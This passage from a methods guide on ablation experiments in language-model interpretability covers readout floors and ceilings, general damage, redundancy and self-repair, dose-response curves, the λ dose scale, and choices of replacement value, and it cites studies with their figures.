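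Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the ablation, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after in a transformer on the bracket task, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in a Mamba model (a different type of network) that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Before claiming that an ablation removed a concept, researchers should train a new probe on the ablated activations.

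### Floor and ceiling

An ablation can't lower a readout that is already at its floor or raise one that is already at its ceiling. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, encountered both limits with GPT-2 Small. In the main task, the model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. In the comparison task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang used 200 examples of each task and scored the right answer by teacher forcing.

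| Task | Accuracy | Average log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99.5% | −0.83 |
| Arithmetic | 0.0% | −7.44 |

No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero. On the copying task, accuracy can fall, but only when another word becomes more probable than the right one. The log-probability has plenty of room to change on both tasks. Even on copying, where the right word was nearly always the most probable, its log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44.

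Huang therefore ranked all 144 heads by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability. The five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying examples lowered it by an average of 0.41 nats on the other half when ablated, compared with 0.03 for random heads. A loss of 0.41 nats would reduce a typical probability from 0.44 to 0.29, which might not change any answers. The order of the heads was also stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves.

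The floor on the arithmetic task could have caused a more serious mistake. Measured by accuracy, no head can have an effect on arithmetic, so any head that matters for copying will look specific to copying. Measured by log-probability, ablating the five heads did affect arithmetic. It lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, only 0.14 less than its effect on copying. This gap was not significantly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078), and in a rerun with 500 examples it shrank to 0.06 (p = 0.274). The selected heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

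Huang also found an error that no choice of readout can fix. GPT-2 Small joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Existing code that was supposed to ablate a head zeroed part of the vector after this step. For example, if two heads output 3 and 1, the matrix might turn them into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Ablating the first head correctly gives (1, −1), but zeroing the first number after mixing gives (0, 2), which still contains output from both heads.

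On the copying task, the effects measured with the faulty code and the correct code had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Floor and ceiling effects did not cause this, because both versions used log-probability. The remedy is to test that the code zeroes exactly one head's output before the mixing step and changes nothing else there.

Information is also lost near a ceiling in newer models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which studied models with around a billion parameters, reports two cases in which ablating a circuit shrank the logit margin but left top-1 accuracy essentially unchanged.

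Sorting prompts by the model's confidence shows whether a result depends on answers close to a ceiling. Armstrong asked each second question on its own, without ablation, and grouped the pairs by the probability the model gave its answer. The figures are averages over the 19 instruction-tuned models.

| Probability of the answer | Pairs | Coupling left after ablating the shared direction | Coupling left after ablating a random direction |
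|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 7,010 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 4,140 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 or higher | 23,050 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Two thirds of the pairs are in the bottom row, where the model was almost certain. If the ablation had only seemed to work because these answers could hardly move, more coupling should have remained in the top row. The remaining coupling was the same in all three rows, and never above 0.17 for any single model in any row. Ablating the random direction left the coupling intact in every row, which shows that each row had coupling to remove.

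The same sorting exposed a weakness in another of Armstrong's results, that the similarity between two questions' directions predicts their coupling. The rank correlation is 0.75 in the most confident group but only 0.53 in the least confident one. Armstrong rightly sorted by confidence in the clean run, because sorting by confidence after the ablation would have grouped the prompts partly by the size of the effect.

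### General damage

An ablation can put a model into a state so unlike any in training that almost every answer fails. One way to detect this is to measure the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Armstrong's results for Gemma-2-27B show why this check matters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

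| Where Armstrong ablated the shared direction | Coupling left | Perplexity, as a multiple of normal | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.00 | 15.4 | −23.2 points |
| Every token except the first | 0.00 | 1.10 | −1.7 points |

Both ablations eliminated the coupling. In the top row, this could be a result of general damage, because the model was badly impaired and a model that can no longer process the questions would show no coupling either. The bottom row makes that explanation unlikely, because the coupling also disappeared there while the model worked almost normally. The first token matters so much because many attention heads direct most of their attention to it, regardless of the text.

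Perplexity and MMLU can miss damage to abilities close to the behavior under study. When the ablation spared the first token, Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity rose by only 0.3% and its MMLU score went up slightly. But when Armstrong asked it single questions, only 60% of its yes-or-no answers stayed the same. The shared direction seems to carry part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the influence of its previous answer. The unrelated tasks should therefore include one with the same format as the main task. For the Dallas question, this could be another one-word completion, such as the opposite of "hot".

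Ablating random components of matched size shows how much damage to expect from removing that much of the model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by about 41 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60 points on arithmetic, but only 1 point on general tasks. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K scores by about 6 points and arithmetic scores by almost nothing, so general damage can't easily explain the larger, math-specific drops.

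The damage from an ablation is hard to interpret without the random comparison. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which combines two types of layer, gave a perplexity of 625. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154, although this varied greatly over the five trials, so the 625 alone is not strong evidence that the model depends on attention. A model can't write sensible text at either level, so neither figure is much use for judging a layer's role in a particular answer.

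Comparing a circuit with random components can also be too easy a test. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. However, ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another.

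The circuits for different tasks shared many of the same MLP layers, and the random sets excluded every component in the circuit. Beating the random set therefore showed that a circuit contained important components, but they could have been important for almost any task. When circuits were made of individual neurons, ablating a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons. To claim that a head matters for the Dallas question in particular, a researcher should compare it with heads that matter for something else.

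### Redundancy

When a component is ablated, backup components and self-repair can mask its contribution, and whether they do can depend on the prompt. In a small experiment, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat received a list of four fruits, then three of them again, and had to name the missing one. The readout was the logit of "Mango" minus the logit of "Orange", and the ablation zeroed all the attention heads in layer 12.

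| Missing fruit | Clean | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Mango | 9.35 | 8.66 |
| Orange | −10.72 | 0.08 |

When mango was missing, 92.6% of the signal survived ablation, so a researcher with only this prompt would have dismissed the layer. But ablation eliminated the model's preference entirely when orange was missing. Patching the layer's attention output from the mango prompt into the orange prompt also moved the readout 80% of the way to its value on the mango prompt, so the layer carried relevant information.

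The natural explanation for why the readout barely changed on the mango prompt is that other components could replace the ablated ones, but it could also be that two effects of the ablation almost cancelled. The gap between the readouts on the two prompts shrank from 20.07 to 8.58, so the model lost more than half of the difference between them. The average of the two readouts rose from −0.7 to 4.4, a general shift towards "Mango". On the mango prompt, the first effect lowered the readout by about as much as the second raised it. A single pair of prompts can't show how general this is, but it is a good reason to make each answer the correct one in half of the prompts.

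Ablating components together is a more direct test for redundancy. With E for the fall in the logit difference, the interaction between components A and B is

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

If two heads can each supply "Texas" alone, the single effects are 0 and the joint effect might be 4, so I is 4. If the model needs both heads, all three effects are 4, so I is −4. If the heads add to the answer independently, I is 0.

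A flip rate can make independent contributions look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process images and text, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 changed the answer, no single head's ablation was enough to change it. The equivalent figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating individual heads still reduced the answer's logit margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 across the models studied, so much of the apparent redundancy came from counting only changed answers.

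It can be difficult to know which components to ablate together, because ablating one at a time can miss redundant ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by grouping heads according to their weights, which determine how strongly one head can read what another writes. One group contained all five known induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating this group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. Ablating a large group is more likely to cause general damage, so the effect needs to be compared with that of ablating a random group.

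Redundancy can also exist within a single layer. In Jiang's four-layer models, projecting out one probe direction removed at most 4.9% of accuracy on two of the tasks, which suggested that the models didn't use the information. Jiang then kept training new probes and projecting out their directions until no probe did better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Projecting out the same number of random directions removed no more than 4%.

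On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions did serious damage because each layer had only 128 dimensions. The comparison is more useful at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance with the probe directions removed and 4% with random ones removed. In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions from a Mamba model. A new probe was then right only 51.4% of the time on a two-way choice, but the model still solved the task. The information could have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, but this result is much stronger evidence that the model didn't need it than a null effect from ablating one direction.

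### A checklist for the pilot

A pilot, a small first run to settle the design, can catch most of these problems.

| Check | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The clean readout on each prompt, and its value when the model has lost the answer | Most clean values are near one end |
| Spread | The clean and ablated values for each prompt | The ablated values are all equal, or can be calculated from the clean ones |
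| Positive control | An intervention that is certain to change the answer | The readout hardly moves |
| Negative control | An ablation that shouldn't affect the answer | The readout moves as much as in the main ablation |

Knowing the range makes effects easier to compare. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends reporting probe scores with a floor, a ceiling and the share of the distance between them that the probe covers. For ablation, Jiang uses a similar measure:

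relative drop = (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

On a two-way choice, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% is a drop of 11% relative to the clean score's margin above chance, while a fall from 55% to 50%, also 5 percentage points, is a relative drop of 100%. When the clean score is this close to chance, a few prompts can change the relative drop a great deal, so it's better to find prompts that the model answers more reliably.

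A positive control should use the same readout as the main experiment. For the Dallas question, a researcher could replace the whole residual stream at "Dallas" in an early layer with the one from the Oakland prompt. Aamir and Bin Adil used a different kind of positive control in their study of models that back down when a user objects. In all eight models, their method found a direction that perfectly separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one. Its failure to find a usable capitulation direction in the smaller models is therefore more informative, but this control doesn't test whether the flip rate would respond to an ablation.

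For their negative control, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that had failed their validation test. The flip rate fell by 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. They take this as evidence that the ablation doesn't disturb models in general. But the interval includes the fall of 4.8 points they found in Qwen2.5-7B, so the control can't rule out an effect of that size. Researchers can use the spread of results in a pilot to estimate how many prompts a negative control needs to rule out such an effect.

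## Varying the strength of the ablation

A full ablation compares the model with and without a component, but does not show the effect of partially removing it. To measure that effect, a researcher can remove the component in steps, run the same prompts at each step, and plot the readout against the amount removed. The amount removed is called the dose, and the plot is called a dose-response curve.

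### Set dose and measured dose

The researcher sets one kind of dose directly. If a is the component's clean activation and v is the value that replaces it in a full ablation, a partial ablation uses

a(α) = (1 − α)a + αv

so that α = 0 leaves the model alone and α = 1 is the full ablation. The number of heads or neurons removed is also a set dose.

A measured dose is the amount of signal the ablation removes, such as the fall in the lens score of "Texas" a few layers later. If three heads supply "Texas" and a researcher removes them one after another, starting with the strongest, plotting the results against the measured dose can give a differently shaped curve than plotting them against the number of heads removed.

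| Heads removed | Fall in the score of "Texas" | Fall in the lead of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The effect levels off when plotted against the number of heads removed, since the third head adds only 0.3. If the researcher removed the heads in the opposite order and their effects still added up, the plot would get steeper. The effect is a straight line in either order when plotted against the amount of signal removed, at 1.5 per unit of "Texas". The first plot bends because the heads carry different amounts of the signal, so the bend isn't evidence of how later layers use it.

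### Summaries of a curve

Let D(α) be the margin of the correct answer over its rival at dose α, and let e(α) = D(0) − D(α) be the effect. Four summaries are useful.

| Summary | Definition | Value if D(α) = D₀ − sα |
|---|---|---|
| Slope near zero | e(α)/α for a very small α | s |
| Half-effect dose | The lowest α at which e(α) is half of e(1) | 0.5 |
| Flip dose | The lowest α at which D(α) reaches zero | D₀/s |
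| Area under the curve | The average of e(α) from α = 0 to α = 1 | s/2 |

Three prompts with straight-line curves show what each summary picks up.

| Item | D₀ | s | D(1) | Flipped at α = 1 | Flip dose | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | Yes | 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | −1 | Yes | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 12 | −9 | Yes | 0.25 | 6 |

At full ablation all three answers have flipped, so the flip rate is 100% and doesn't distinguish the items. The flip dose separates B from the others but is the same for A and C, although the component matters three times as much to C. A flips early because the model was barely confident to begin with, and C flips early because the component has such a large effect on it. The slope separates C from the others but is the same for A and B.

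A plot of the flip rate against α has the same problem. In the example, the flip rate jumps from 0 to 67% at α = 0.25 and to 100% at α = 0.75, but the plot doesn't show whether the early flips came from weak answers or strong effects. Reporting the clean margin together with the slope distinguishes the two. A researcher doesn't need the intermediate doses in this example, because the fall in the margin at α = 1 equals the slope.

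Intermediate doses are informative when the curve bends. These three effects all start at 0, end at 4, and have a clean margin of 3.

| Shape | e(α) | Slope near zero | Half-effect dose | Flip dose | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4α | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Early | 8α − 4α² | 8 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 2.67 |
| Late | 4α² | 0 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

We would expect a late curve if the rest of the model can make up for a small loss but not a large one. Methods that estimate an ablation's effect from a gradient effectively use the slope near zero ablation strength, so they would estimate the full effect as 4, 8 and 0 for the three curves, although it is 4 for each.

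The half-effect dose means little when the full effect is close to zero, and positive and negative parts of the area can cancel if the effect changes sign as the dose increases. Some prompts never flip, so they have no flip dose, and leaving them out makes the average too low. It's better to report the share of prompts that never flip and a median flip dose that counts them as above 1.

### Where ordinary ablations fall on a common scale

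The scale α runs from the clean activation to whatever replacement the researcher chose, so α = 1 can mean quite different things in two experiments. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale with fixed reference points. They pair each prompt x with a partner x′ that has the opposite answer. For a single neuron with activations a(x) and a(x′), let m be their midpoint and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation on x with any value v then gives the dose

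λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The clean activation has λ = 1. At λ = 0, the neuron's activation is midway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1, the neuron takes its value from the other prompt, which is ordinary activation patching. Moving the activation a fraction α of the way to that value gives λ = 1 − 2α.

Dividing by Δ has a large effect on standard ablations. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.6 over all prompts and is 4 on a randomly drawn prompt. One pair has activations of 5 and 1, and the other has 3.2 and 2.8, so both have a midpoint of 3.

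| Ablation | v | λ for the pair with 5 and 1 | λ for the pair with 3.2 and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | −15 |
| Mean | 2.6 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Resample | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |

Mean ablation nearly neutralizes the neuron in the first pair and pushes it well past the opposite answer in the second. Resampling leaves half of the signal in the first pair but strengthens it fivefold in the second, so it hardly counts as an ablation there. Averaging over the two pairs would hide these differences.

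The spread occurs in real models too. Ahmad and colleagues used the names task to place mean ablation of two attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the scale. The median dose was 0.03 for head 9.6 and 0.00 for head 9.9, as one would hope with a balanced set of prompts. But 40% of the pairs for head 9.6 fell outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for head 9.9. They measured the placement of zero and mean ablation, but derived that of resampling from the average and spread of the values being drawn.

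Calculating λ takes only two clean runs, so a researcher can check where an ablation will fall on the scale before running it. But the scale requires a natural partner prompt with the opposite answer. For the Dallas question, the partner could be the Oakland prompt, with "Austin" against "Sacramento" as the readout.

### How the answer responds

In the main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs it answered correctly, which numbered between 478 and 598. The readout was the average logit across spellings of one answer, such as "true" and "True", minus the average across spellings of the other.

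In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of this margin. For three of the models, the margin, summed over the true and the false statement, changed with the core's dose as follows.

| Model | λ = 1 (clean) | λ = −1 | λ = −3 | λ = −5 | λ = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 3.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 | −12.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −5.6 | −7.1 |
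| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 8.5 | −4.7 | −15.8 | −23.4 |

Completely swapping the neurons to the partner's value (λ = −1) removes more than half of the margin, but the average answer is still right in all three models. The flip dose lies between λ = −1 and λ = −3, where the neurons have values that neither statement would produce. The flip dose would therefore describe the model in an artificial state, while the fall in the margin at λ = −1 describes it within its normal range.

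The curves also differ in shape. Llama's margin falls by about 5 at every step, whereas the drops shrink from 6.7 to 1.6 in Gemma and from 13.2 to 7.6 in Qwen. A researcher who tested Gemma only at λ = −7 and divided the drop by the distance in λ would get a slope of 2.1 per unit, compared with 2.6 inside the normal range.

### Self-repair as a constant slope

Ahmad and colleagues built the scale to study self-repair. Earlier studies had usually deleted a component and looked for others whose contribution rose. A single deletion can't show whether a compensating component switches on when another's contribution is missing or always responds in proportion to its input.

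To separate these possibilities, they measured a later component's contribution E at several doses. With the core held at dose λ, they replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much of the correct answer's margin disappeared. They did this for 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core, which they had chosen because the weights tie them to words such as "true", "false" or "fake". The proposed law is a straight line:

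E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because the more the core pushes towards the right answer, the more the component pushes back. Removing the core's signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. A component with a positive γ is a relay and passes the core's signal on.

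The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The test concerned only the slope, not how well a line fit the data. A few of the 68 fit a line poorly, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of about 0.1 when true and false statements share one intercept.

Ahmad and colleagues tested for linearity separately by fitting the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, with an intercept for each type of statement, and then running new doses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for 91% of the variance at the new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. The median error was 9% of each component's range.

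That is good evidence against a sharp switch, but weaker evidence for a line over other smooth curves. The new doses lay between the old ones, where interpolating between neighboring measurements gave a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, in units of measurement noise, and a quadratic curve gave a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that adding a quadratic term changes γ by less than its standard error. But because the doses are spaced evenly on both sides of zero, a quadratic term would barely change the slope even if the data were strongly curved. The variance explained by the line is a better measure of how well the linear law fits.

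The law stops holding at about λ = −1. One layer-27 neuron in Qwen, tied to the word "false", shows how it fails. The measured values are averages over true and false statements.

| λ | Contribution on the fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.95 | −2.87 |
| −1 | −0.63 | −0.51 |
| −3 | 1.70 | 3.08 |
| −5 | 4.02 | 4.20 |
| −7 | 6.34 | 4.37 |

In the clean model, this neuron pushes against the right answer by nearly 3 logits. This effect shrinks as the core weakens, and past full inversion the neuron supports the original answer. The response first grows faster than the line and then flattens, so the curve is S-shaped and nearly straight only in the middle. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond full inversion.

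In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues tested components that other researchers had chosen. The core consisted of heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy the right name to the output. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. The response of head 11.10 fell and then rose. When they varied the ablation strength of head 10.7 together with that of the core, the response of head 11.10 became linear, which suggests that most of the core's influence had reached it through head 10.7.

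Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. In the three neurons they checked, the final rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change, compared with up to about 30% that Rushing and Nanda found for single heads. The figures are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues limit theirs to swaps, and swapping in the opposite signal need not shorten the final vector as deletion does.

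The main limitation is that, apart from the names task in GPT-2 Small, all the evidence comes from one task with a single answer token. Selecting directions by their vocabulary probably affected the ratio of counterweights to relays, and a model that writes whole sentences might compensate in other ways. The narrower point about ablation doses follows from the definition of λ, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

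### Removing more heads

Researchers can also vary the strength of an ablation by changing the number of components they remove. On the names task, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads in GPT-2 Small that mainly write the right name. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 0.28 logits, or 11%, from 2.57 in the clean model. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. A researcher who removed only the first three heads would have concluded that the model hardly needed them.

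A head can have no net effect in the clean model and still respond to the core at every dose, so a constant slope can be compatible with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, for example, the head contributes 0 in the clean model, 0.1 when the core is neutral and 0.2 when the core is inverted. A true switch might give 0, 0 and 0.2, which differs only at the middle dose.

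Gong and colleagues looked for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grew when the main heads were absent. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

They also tested whether any equally strong disturbance would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they took the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output logits. When they removed these sets instead, the backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, which is slightly worse than chance. Two ablations with the same measured dose can thus have quite different effects, so reporting the dose as a change in output does not replace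 reporting which components were removed.

### Why sorting by a measured dose can mislead

A measured dose is partly a result of the ablation, so using it to select or group prompts can create a spurious effect or hide a real one.

Suppose a full ablation is meant to remove "Texas" on 100 prompts. On 60 of them, the "Texas" score falls sharply and the answer's margin falls by 3. On the other 40, later layers restore most of the signal, and the margin falls by 0.5. The average effect is 2. A researcher who drops the 40 prompts because the ablation seemed not to work will report an effect of 3, which is too high because it excludes the prompts on which later layers compensated for the ablation.

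Selecting which runs to analyze can even produce an apparent effect where there is none. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations inside eight open-weight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed, then compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing was altered. No model told the two kinds of run apart by more than a negligible margin. A model that did might only have been reacting to damage in its own output, so a researcher might naturally look only at runs whose output barely changed.

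Comparing only the runs with little disturbance to all the sham runs can produce a false effect. Suppose half of the prompts are stable and half are fragile, and the model's answers report a change on 10% of the stable prompts and 50% of the fragile ones, with or without an intervention. The true effect is then zero. Because interventions disturb the output mainly on fragile prompts, nearly all the runs with little disturbance use stable prompts, and their rate is about 10%. The sham runs, which have no intervention to disturb the output, include both kinds of prompt, and their rate is 30%. The comparison therefore shows an effect of about −20 percentage points.

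Ferrara revised the statistical model for this reason. An earlier form used the measured change in the output as the dose, and the new one uses the dose the experimenter set:

log-odds of reporting a change = β₀ + β₁z + z·g(δ) + (effects of the item, site and model)

Here z is 1 for an intervention and 0 for a sham run, δ is the set dose, and g is a curve that starts at zero and can only rise. The term β₁ measures the ability to detect the intervention that remains as the dose approaches zero. Ferrara converts β₁ into a difference in probability, m₀, and divides m₀ by m̄, the average difference over all doses. The share of detection due to damaged output would then be 1 − m₀/m̄.

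The paper doesn't report this share because m̄ was only 0.0014. The share would be 29% if m₀ were 0.001 and −43% if it were 0.002, so noise would determine the share. The model also requires checking which interventions affected the task answer, which Ferrara hadn't yet done on the data. Restricting the analysis to those interventions again selects by outcome. Ferrara acknowledges this and treats them as a subgroup, without claiming to have made a correction. Each sham run goes into the same group as its paired intervention run, which would remove the false effect in the example above. The result would still apply only to prompts that respond in a certain way.

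At a dose of exactly zero, the intervention run and the sham run are the same computation, so the true difference between them must be zero. A positive estimate at zero dose (β₁) could only mean that detection rises steeply somewhere below the lowest dose in the experiment. The conclusions such an estimate can support therefore depend on how low that dose is.

Measured doses are still useful. Ferrara used one to set the strength of a random control direction before the comparison, aiming for the same average change in the output as the real intervention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two average changes were within about 1% of each other. This method adjusts a whole condition and keeps every prompt. Plotting the average effect at each set dose against the average signal removed at that dose is also safe, as long as the same prompts contribute to every point.

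A dose that can be calculated from the clean run is safer still. The fall in h·d at the ablated layer is α(h·d), so it works well as a dose, although it is useless as a result. The same is true of λ. Comparing different prompts by such a dose can still mislead, because pairs with a small Δ receive large doses from mean ablation and may be unusual in other ways. Running every prompt at every dose avoids this problem.

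### Choosing the doses

For a scale factor, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are reasonable starting doses. The run at 0 should reproduce the clean model exactly, which tests the code. If the pilot shows that the curve bends or the answer flips between two of these doses, extra runs are most useful between them. Huang and Liu used small steps in this way to narrow down the dose at which the answer flipped. Very small doses can give unreliable estimates of the slope near zero, because the effect shrinks with the dose while the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic doesn't.

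Most doses should lie within the component's range of activations on real prompts. Before the main run, a researcher can calculate λ for each pair and count how many values fall outside −1 to 1. Stronger doses can show where a response flattens, but the researcher should show them in a separate part of the plot and exclude them when fitting the slope.

The effect needs to be measured at both ends of the range, because it is harder to predict there. When Ahmad and colleagues left out one dose at a time and predicted its effect from the other four, the typical error was about 1.5 standard errors for the three inner doses and 3 for the two outer ones. A researcher who tests α only up to 0.75 and extends the line to 1 is making the less accurate kind of prediction.

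A higher setting doesn't always mean a stronger intervention. Ferrara multiplied activations by a factor, so a factor of 1 changed nothing, while 0.5 and 1.5 were both interventions. The doses therefore had to be ordered by their distance from 1. Ferrara also gives most weight to doses that leave accuracy on the original task unchanged, because general damage is less likely to explain the effects at those doses. This compares fixed doses rather than selecting individual runs by their result.

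### When two points are enough

If the readout changes linearly with ablation strength, the clean run and the full ablation are enough to determine the whole curve. A component's direct contribution to a logit difference is exactly linear when the final rescaling stays fixed, because halving the component's output vector halves its contribution. The two runs are also enough for readouts that the ablation determines by construction, since testing more strengths would only repeat the same arithmetic.

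In other cases, a single run at α = 0.5 gives a quick test of whether D changes linearly with α. If it does, D(0.5) is the average of D(0) and D(1). An S-shaped curve can also meet this condition. For example, if the effect is e(α) = 4(3α² − 2α³), it is 2 at α = 0.5, the same as on a straight line from 0 to 4, but at α = 0.25 it is 0.63 instead of 1. Additional runs at α = 0.25 and 0.75 would reveal this.

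The test should use individual prompts, since the average margin can fall in a straight line even when no single prompt's margin does. This happens if each margin collapses suddenly, but at doses spread evenly between 0 and 1. Conversely, flip rates may follow a smooth S-curve even though every margin falls in a straight line.

Some questions don't require a curve. To find out whether the model gives the same answer without a component, a researcher needs only the full ablation. A researcher ranking a hundred heads usually learns more by using the extra runs to test more prompts, after checking on a few heads that their order is the same at α = 0.5 and α = 1. A curve is worth the extra runs when the claim concerns a threshold, a backup component that takes over, or the ablation strength at which an answer changes, because two runs can't distinguish these from a steady decline.

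## Replacement value, position, scale and controls

After choosing a readout and a dose, an experimenter still has to decide what to replace the activation with, which token to measure at, whether to divide the effect by anything, and what to compare it with. Papers often leave some of these choices unstated, though any of them can change the result as much as the choice of readout can.

### What the replacement leaves in place

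*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on prompt x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is the part specific to x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a component outputs 3 on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half, and we measure the damage from an ablation as the squared distance between the original value and its replacement.

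| Ablation | Replacement | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 17 |
| Resample | 3 or 5, at random | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 |

None of the replacements depends on the prompt, so all three ablations remove the same information about it. Most of the damage from zero ablation (16 of the 17) comes from losing the constant 4.

Li and Janson argue that only the smallest such figure measures a component's importance. If one replacement removes all information about the prompt and does little damage, the extra damage from another replacement must come from something other than the loss of that information. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the clean ones on average. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better, even one drawn at random, because its expected loss is an average over constants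 and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. In the example, a* is the mean. No formula gives a* for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of its loss under resample ablation and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one produced by swapping in activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

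Optimal ablation can understate a head's importance because a* depends on the prompts. If "Austin" were the answer to 90% of them, a* might encode Texas, and a head that supplies the state would look unimportant. A balanced set of answers prevents this, and a* should come from different prompts than the ones used to measure the effect.

### When zero and mean ablation agree

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention when the mean μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each one reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The correlation between the two reductions was at least 0.988 in the models whose average activations were almost zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where they often were not close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of activations, and the overall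 mean was so small that using it instead of zero changed the median KL divergence by only about 2%. When the mean is this close to zero, the two methods are almost guaranteed to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of robustness.

Better evidence comes from Li and Subramani, who repeated their circuit experiments with mean ablation. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating the five selected heads lowered GSM8K scores by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 Small by their effect on factual recall, and the first MLP layer ranked first whether the researchers used zeros, means or activations from another prompt. Large effects from ablating many components,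 or a whole layer, seem to remain large when the replacement value changes.

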